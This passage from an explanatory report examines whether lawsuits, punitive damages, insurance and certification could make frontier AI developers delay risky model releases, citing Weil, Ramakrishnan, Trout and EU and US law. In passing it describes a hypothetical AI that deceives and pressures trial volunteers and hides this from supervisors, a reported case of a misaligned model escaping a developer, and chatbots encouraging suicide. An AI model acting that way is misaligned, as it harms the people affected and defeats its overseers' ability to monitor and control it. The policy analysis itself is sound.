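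The change in share price also reflects only the part of the news that investors didn't expect. The jury had already ruled against Meta in September, and investors who feared the $35 billion or more that the state wanted would have been relieved by $25 billion. They may also have expected Meta to reduce the award on appeal. The price could therefore have risen slightly that day even if investors took the case quite seriously.

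In a similar case in July 2019, Facebook's shares closed up 1.8 percent after reporters learned that the Federal Trade Commission had approved a $5 billion privacy settlement with the company. The rise added roughly $10 billion to Facebook's value, twice the fine. Facebook had told investors in April that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion, so most of the bad news was already reflected in the share price. Critics still took the rise as proof that the fine was too small. The fine equaled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue, about the same proportion as the states' maximum in 2026.

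The terms that came with the 2019 fine may have affected product decisions more than the fine itself. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launching it and document its decisions. Few other legal duties on technology companies apply to every launch. But Facebook does the reviews itself, so the order can delay a product until the paperwork is done but gives no outsider the power to stop it.

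A company can also change its products without any visible fall in its share price. Meta accepted the two-hour limit as part of a settlement that cost at most 1 percent of its market value. Even a sharp fall might not force Meta to act, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

### How an insurer could influence a release

A frontier AI developer would find these sums harder to pay than Meta does. A $17.2 billion bill would equal about three months of Anthropic's revenue, compared with one month of Meta's. Companies often insure against large losses, and an insurer that might have to pay has its own reasons to want the company to be careful.

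Suppose an insurer expects to pay $10 million a year in claims over a chatbot. If testing the chatbot in long conversations before each release would reduce that to $7 million, the insurer can offer a discount of up to $3 million to a developer that does the testing. The developer saves money as long as the tests cost less than the discount. The insurer could also make the tests a condition of coverage. A developer that launched before finishing them would then have to pay any claims itself, which gives it a direct reason to delay the release.

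Insurance could also correct one of the main weaknesses of lawsuits, the long wait between an injury and a payment. A developer pays for insurance in advance, so a careless release can raise its premium at the next renewal, perhaps years before a verdict.

But insurance also weakens a company's own reason to take care. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm only when their influence outweighs this effect. They can increase their influence by monitoring the companies they insure, making them pay part of each claim, and refusing claims from those that break the policy's terms. Insurers have competed for business by charging too little, and some have encouraged companies to comply only on paper or hide information. Trout expects insurers to help more with catastrophes that hurt outsiders than with ordinary product accidents, which companies already have a reason to prevent because they could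 lose customers.

Two precedents are encouraging. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and its safety standards became widely used. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also cites a project that pooled data on medical malpractice claims and used them to improve practice, which helped reduce deaths. In both cases, insurers or researchers could study many similar accidents before deciding what to recommend.

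AI changes too quickly for that approach to work well. An insurer that prices a yearly policy in January may be covering a different model by March, and claims over the old model are only a partial guide to the new one's risk. Trout and colleagues suggest setting prices partly by testing how a system currently performs, much as insurers of computer networks can hire people to try to break in. This is sensible but depends on good tests. The tests that OpenAI's staff rushed through before launching GPT-4o were not designed to find the emotional dependence that later led to lawsuits.

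### The insurance that AI companies can get

In mid-2026, most insurance for accidents involving AI agents was what insurers call silent coverage. Under silent coverage, an ordinary policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, so the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced. A company with this coverage pays the same premium whether it tests its AI system for a year or not at all. Insurers may also misjudge their customers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

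Insurers have begun to write exclusions instead. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. An exclusion can make a company more careful, because the company has to pay for its own mistakes. But it also removes an outside insurer that might have checked the company's work.

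Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times, which gives them particular reason to be wary of frontier developers. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a serious flaw in one model could cause thousands of claims at once.

The lack of coverage may restrain the businesses that use AI more than the companies that develop it. In one survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60 percent of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors. More than 90 percent of respondents to another survey wanted insurance designed for the risks of advanced AI. If customers held back for long enough, developers would lose sales and have a reason to make their models more reliable. So far, though, demand has grown quickly, with business spending on frontier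 AI rising by more than 300 percent in 2025.

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars in coverage by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. For the worst disasters, they suggest a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Their forecast may be optimistic, since several of them work for insurers, brokers or a company that specializes in insuring AI, and would benefit from a larger market.

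Frontier developers seem to have had much less coverage so far. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Awards of $6 million in each of the 33 suits now grouped in San Francisco would total about $200 million, so a $300 million policy might cover them if its terms allowed. It would cover only a small part of the losses from thousands of suits or one major disaster, and an insurer that owes at most $300 million has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond that.

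The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. OpenAI had discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures, but said it did not have one. Anthropic was using some of its own money for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. A developer that pays its own claims has a reason to prevent them, as long as it can afford to pay. But with a reserve or a captive, there is no independent insurer that could charge more to cover a risky launch or refuse to cover it.

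No insurer is publicly known to have made a frontier developer change or postpone a model. Insurance policies are usually confidential, so an insurer could have demanded extra tests without this becoming public. But with coverage limits this low and developers considering paying claims themselves, insurers have probably had little influence over when new models are released.

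## Whether liability could restrain frontier AI developers

OpenAI kept releasing models while dozens of people sued it, and its insurers don't appear to have slowed it down. Some legal scholars blame the current rules, which make developers pay for only a small part of the risk they create, and want courts or legislators to make careless releases more expensive. Others doubt that lawsuits could handle the largest risks under any rules.

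### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the most detailed case for liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to pay for. A developer could therefore compensate every ordinary victim in full and still take far too much risk.

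Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to some AI development, as they already do to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Weil would also let juries award punitive damages after a small accident for the much larger one that the same conduct might have caused.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives an example. A company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each lose $100,000, for a total of $10 million. A jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

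0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each of the 100 plaintiffs would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

An award of this size could affect a release date. Suppose another 30 days of testing would have halved the 0.2 percent risk, and the delay would have cost the developer $280 million, the earlier estimate for a company of Anthropic's size. If a revealing accident and a successful suit were certain to follow, the testing would save $1 billion in punitive damages, far more than the delay would cost. If the chance of both were one in five, it would save only $200 million, and the developer would do better to launch without the extra testing. The jury could multiply the award by five to correct for this, but it would then have to estimate two very uncertain numbers instead of one.

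American courts would resist such awards. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensatory damages. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Weil adds in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that no precedent bases punitive damages on unrealized risks. He is a little too pessimistic there, because in 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and Weil wants the awards even without bad faith. He thinks they are more likely to come through legislation.

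Weil prefers liability to detailed safety rules because a regulator has to judge a model's danger in advance, while a jury can examine how the model failed. Rules also tend to require precautions that people already know about, and nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe. A company that must pay for every injury has a reason to look for better precautions.

Other advocates propose narrower versions. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, offers legislators a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends strict liability for only some AI harms and suggests that lighter rules may suit technology that proves safer than what it replaces, such as future self-driving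 cars.

### What developers already owe

Developers can be liable without any new law. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a primer from the research organization RAND, explains that a developer already has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. The duty covers how a company develops, tests, stores and releases a model. If thieves stole a poorly guarded model and used it in an attack, the victims could sue the developer for negligence.

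Product liability fits less well when harm occurs before a sale. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) mentions the first known case in which a misaligned model escaped from the developer using it internally and caused trouble outside. No customer had bought anything, but negligence law could still apply.

Courts judge reasonable care partly by what other companies do. If most developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, one that doesn't will have trouble defending itself. The RAND report therefore advises safety-minded developers to publicize their methods, because a precaution that becomes common can raise the legal standard for everyone. In principle, one careful company could slow its rivals this way, since they would have to run the same tests or risk being found negligent.

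But the standard is quite uncertain. An accident with victims in 30 states could expose a developer to 30 versions of it, each applied by a jury. The RAND primer warns that this uncertainty could make some developers too cautious and lead others to ignore the risk altogether. It also increases the pressure to settle, and settlements keep courts from clarifying the standard.

### When the damage exceeds the company's value

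Ramakrishnan imagines a judgment-proof developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs. The costs in the last two columns follow from his figures.

| Safety program | Price | Remaining risk | Expected cost to developer under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2 percent | $100 million | $4 billion |
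| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive program, but the developer would buy the basic one. Ramakrishnan, like Shavell, expects a negligence rule to work better, but by his own numbers the improvement may be small. If courts required the comprehensive program, it would cost the developer $200 million with no further liability, and the basic program would still be cheaper at $60 million. If courts accepted the advanced program as reasonable, the developer would buy that one for $50 million.

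In this example, the size of the company matters more than the choice of rule. A developer with $40 billion to lose would buy the comprehensive program under either rule. Meta is worth enough to pay for a $200 billion disaster, though not for a much larger one. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt it, so under strict liability it has no reason to choose the safer release.

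Liability could even make a failing company more reckless. After one disaster, a developer that expects to go bankrupt has little to lose from a second, and might rush out a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

Weil proposes collecting punitive damages earlier, after near misses that the company can afford to pay for. He concedes that this won't deter developers who expect few near misses. In comments on his summary of the proposal, he also acknowledges that a company might prevent small accidents without making a large one less likely. He would therefore limit punitive damages to cases where the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of a large one.

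Weil's mechanism also requires an injured plaintiff, and a near miss may not produce one. If a model escapes from a company's computers and an engineer shuts it down an hour later, the incident may reveal a serious danger without causing anyone a loss to sue over.

### Whether a release can be negligent in itself

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about what negligence law can do to restrain release decisions. Weil argues that a court can fault a company for skipping a precaution but not for building or deploying the system at all, so victims would lose if nobody could have made the model safe. Only strict liability would then give the developer a reason to wait.

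Ramakrishnan replies that courts sometimes treat the decision to sell as negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was unforeseeable. The companies say they took reasonable precautions, probably because telling a jury that they had released something they couldn't control would not help their defense.

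Ramakrishnan seems right about the doctrine, but the drug is an easy case because it has few uses and clinical trials measure its benefits and harms. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and few juries would decide that it should never have been released. They might more readily find that a careful company would have waited a month to finish its tests, which is close to what the Raines allege about GPT-4o. Negligence liability may therefore work better for delaying a release than for preventing one.

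Strict liability could also keep useful models off the market. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it might withdraw the model, even though most students use it honestly. Weil would have developers pay for the harm and the government subsidize the benefits separately. That works in theory, but someone would have to decide how large a subsidy such a model deserves, and legislators may never approve it.

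### Proof, misuse and open-weight models

The need to prove causation could defeat many negligence claims. If a developer skipped a month of testing, the plaintiff has to show that the tests would have found the problem and that the developer would have fixed it. Weil doubts that plaintiffs can usually do this with a system whose workings nobody fully understands.

Courts have often relaxed this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of good claims. If a company failed to warn about a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Judges eased the rules for people with cancer from asbestos, who could rarely prove which company's fibers had made them ill. Ramakrishnan expects the same leniency in AI cases where evidence of carelessness is strong. He would also let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a child to commit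 suicide. That would help injured users more than victims of a cyberattack, because the model in a cyberattack may have done exactly what the attacker asked.

When a third party misuses a model, most American courts ask whether the developer could have foreseen it. Developers publicly discuss the danger of their models helping someone build a weapon, which makes it harder for them to argue that they could not have foreseen such misuse. But the RAND report predicts that states will disagree, as they have over guns, and some courts may refuse to hold a developer responsible for a criminal's choices, even foreseeable ones.

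Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem worse. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of how people use it, but when attackers run a copy on their own computers, the victims may never learn which model it was. Releasing the weights can therefore reduce a developer's legal exposure even though it is the riskier kind of release. Negligence law offsets this somewhat, because a jury can ask why the developer released the weights at all, but only if the victims can identify the developer.

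Tort suits cannot address some harms from open models. Weil gives the example of Meta releasing a model from which Chinese companies learn enough to catch up with OpenAI, which then rushes to release a dangerous model. If OpenAI's model caused an accident, no court would make Meta pay for it. Weil accepts that open models may need direct regulation.

Liability also gives developers a reason not to look for evidence that could be used against them, as the economic theory predicts. Ramakrishnan considers this especially troubling in AI, because hardly anyone outside the frontier companies has the knowledge and equipment to study the risks. He suggests that legislators add damages when a company that injures someone has failed to investigate and disclose the harm, or has not employed independent evaluators. In some catastrophes, directors could be personally liable for not hiring such evaluators.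 These penalties would make it more expensive not to investigate, but a developer that expects nobody to trace the harm back to it would still prefer not to.

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 American experts to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts were doubtful about most of them. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and ranked mandatory audits among the least promising. They answered in early 2025 and considered political feasibility as well as effectiveness, so the low ranking doesn't show that audits would fail.

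### Slow courts and fast-changing models

Any verdict on GPT-4o will come long after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Replacing a model quickly doesn't end the developer's liability for it. But a verdict in 2028 on a model from 2024 would give the company little guidance about a model it plans to launch the next week.

Weil replies that companies respond to the awards they expect, before any verdict. This is a good reason to prefer a statute, because a legislature can announce its rules before the first case and courts can't. The Illinois biometric law shows that fixed damages can keep a product off the market before anyone sues. Weil's reply doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because the proposed awards depend on a jury's estimate of the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. A developer would find that estimate much harder to predict than the Illinois law's $1,000 per user.

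The objection gets stronger if AI improves very quickly. Weil acknowledges that in a "hard takeoff," in which AI systems become vastly more capable within a short time, the first cases would not get through the courts soon enough to make anyone more careful. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026, however, he thought dangerous capabilities were emerging and that independent bodies needed the power to check developers before any harm occurred.

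### Compulsory insurance and private certification

A legislature could make the threat of liability affect developers before launch by requiring them to buy insurance. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up enough money instead. Unlike an ordinary lawsuit, this requirement could stop a release directly, and it would give insurers much of the power of a licensing agency.

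Trout gives several reasons why insurance could make frontier developers more careful. They are racing for market share, and some founders may be overconfident. Safety research is expensive and often helps rivals who didn't pay for it. A serious accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. An insurer that covered all the large developers would have a reason to pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone.

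But Trout doesn't expect this to happen without a law, and he warns against a broad requirement to insure every kind of AI accident. He would require coverage only for catastrophes and encourage the major developers to use one specialized insurer, preferably a mutual that they own. He would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement with a captive insurer that covers only the developer's own risks. A mutual would have an advantage over competing insurers because a developer couldn't switch to a less demanding one. But it would also put the companies in charge of judging one another, and they might all prefer lenient tests.

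No private insurer could cover the worst AI catastrophes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew in the same way. They suggest adding government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster occurs.

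Government support brings back part of the original problem, since taxpayers would carry a risk that developers create. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a similar arrangement for nuclear power, requiring power companies to buy insurance and limiting their liability beyond it. Weil rejects it as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the law can leave safety to them and use insurance mainly to compensate victims. For AI developers, the fear of having to pay damages may be the main reason to be careful.

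In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes instead to reward AI developers with less liability if they meet a heightened standard of care. The government would authorize private bodies to certify developers that choose to join. If a developer met the certifying body's standard, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the developer in tort. Several bodies would compete, and the government could oversee them to keep them from attracting developers with easy standards.

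Ball proposes certifying the whole company rather than each model, which suits an industry where, as he notes, companies adjust their models almost weekly. A certifier could also examine internal use and security, which customers never see, and could act in weeks, while a court takes years.

The trade is risky for the public because misuse is the kind of harm most likely to hurt people who aren't customers. If a certifier approved a careless developer, the victims of a cyberattack could be unable to recover their losses from the developer. A developer that doesn't fear misuse suits also has little reason to submit to inspection to avoid them, so Ball's plan would work best if courts or legislators first made those suits a greater threat to developers. California legislators considered a similar bill in 2025 but did not pass it that year.

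### Three sizes of harm

Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single liability rule suits every AI harm. Likewise, most arguments about whether liability restrains developers apply to some harms but not others.

| | Repeated injuries to users | One large accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Suicides after chatbot conversations | A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals | An engineered pandemic |
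| Can the developer pay? | Yes | Probably, if it is a large company | No |
| Can victims prove the cause? | Chat logs help, but illness has many causes | Easier if the developer ran the model itself | Courts may not be working |
| Do earlier cases reveal the cost? | Increasingly | Barely | Only through near misses |
| Closest past cases | Instagram, ChatGPT and Autopilot suits | Large oil spills | None |

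Product liability already handles repeated injuries, and bankruptcy is hardly a problem in these cases. Strict liability would make them easier to win, but developers would probably still respond by changing features. Weil's punitive damages would add much only if the plaintiffs could show that the chatbot's behavior was a sign of a larger danger.

Liability is most likely to delay a launch when a single accident could cost tens of billions of dollars. BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 cost the company about $65 billion, and BP survived. If a month of testing lowered the chance of an AI accident of that size by one percentage point, it would save $650 million in expected damages. A developer certain that it would have to pay damages five years later would value that saving at about $400 million today, more than the $280 million cost of the delay. If the developer had only an even chance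 of having to pay, the saving would be worth about $200 million, and it would launch without the delay. The rules on misuse and causation affect that chance, so they could determine whether the developer waits. BP knew what the Exxon Valdez spill had cost Exxon and still had a larger spill, so even the threat of very large damages may not prevent an accident.

Nearly every argument for ordinary lawsuits fails when the harm is a catastrophe, because the developer can't pay the damages and there may be no later case in which others could apply the lesson. Near-miss damages and compulsory insurance are meant to solve these problems, but courts have never awarded near-miss damages in the way Weil proposes, and no insurer has enough money to cover a catastrophe. The past cases that restrained companies before an injury mostly involved permits, such as Waymo's in California, and are a better precedent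 here than any damages award.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in extending product liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so European developers and importers can't rely on OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. Member countries have to write the directive into their own laws by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market from that date.

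A person who sues under the directive has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not negligence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Under the directive, a product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists. This should reduce the worry, common among American device makers, that improving a product will help people who sue over the old one.

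The directive's reach is still limited. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and some lost data, but it doesn't provide for punitive damages or cover a company's business losses. It exempts free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially. A developer can also defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defense. The directive should do much more to help people injured by chatbots than to deter a catastrophe. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

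The United States has no general federal law on AI liability. Ramakrishnan lists the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would let people sue developers in federal court under product liability principles. Another 2025 Senate bill, the RISE Act, would protect developers from some suits over tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use, if the developers publish technical information about their models. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both expire when the current Congress ends in January.

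States have done more. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from arguing that they aren't responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation or negligence, and the law doesn't create a new claim.

Congress could still override state rules. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas defended as a way to spare developers differing state liability rules. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, objected that it would remove emerging accountability and put nothing in its place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. The federal efforts had not stopped New York's new safety law by November 2026, when the state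 was registering developers under it, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Whether a future federal override would block ordinary negligence suits depends on its wording. A law that blocked only state safety statutes could leave those suits alone, but one that covered all state requirements for AI might block them too. The Supreme Court gave medical device makers that kind of protection in 2008.

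California's and New York's AI safety laws could help plaintiffs prove negligence, though neither gives injured people a right to sue. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. If a developer promised to run a test and skipped it, a plaintiff could cite the promise. If several rivals described a precaution that the developer doesn't take, the plaintiff could cite their disclosures as evidence of industry custom. SB 53's findings also state that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

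This could matter because, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes, developers' practices are often highly opaque. An incident report could also show that a company knew about a danger before it launched its next model, which is relevant to punitive damages. But the laws focus on catastrophic risks, so they would be much less helpful to a family suing over a chatbot.

Published plans can also weaken the standard of care. Each developer writes its own plan, and its lawyers will want it to promise as little as possible. If every company tests for only a week, a week becomes the custom, though courts can still find it inadequate. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most tugs didn't carry radios, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care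 requires.

A plaintiff could make the same argument about a week of safety testing, but would need an expert to explain what a longer test might have found. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the leading independent testers used to work for the frontier companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for model access.
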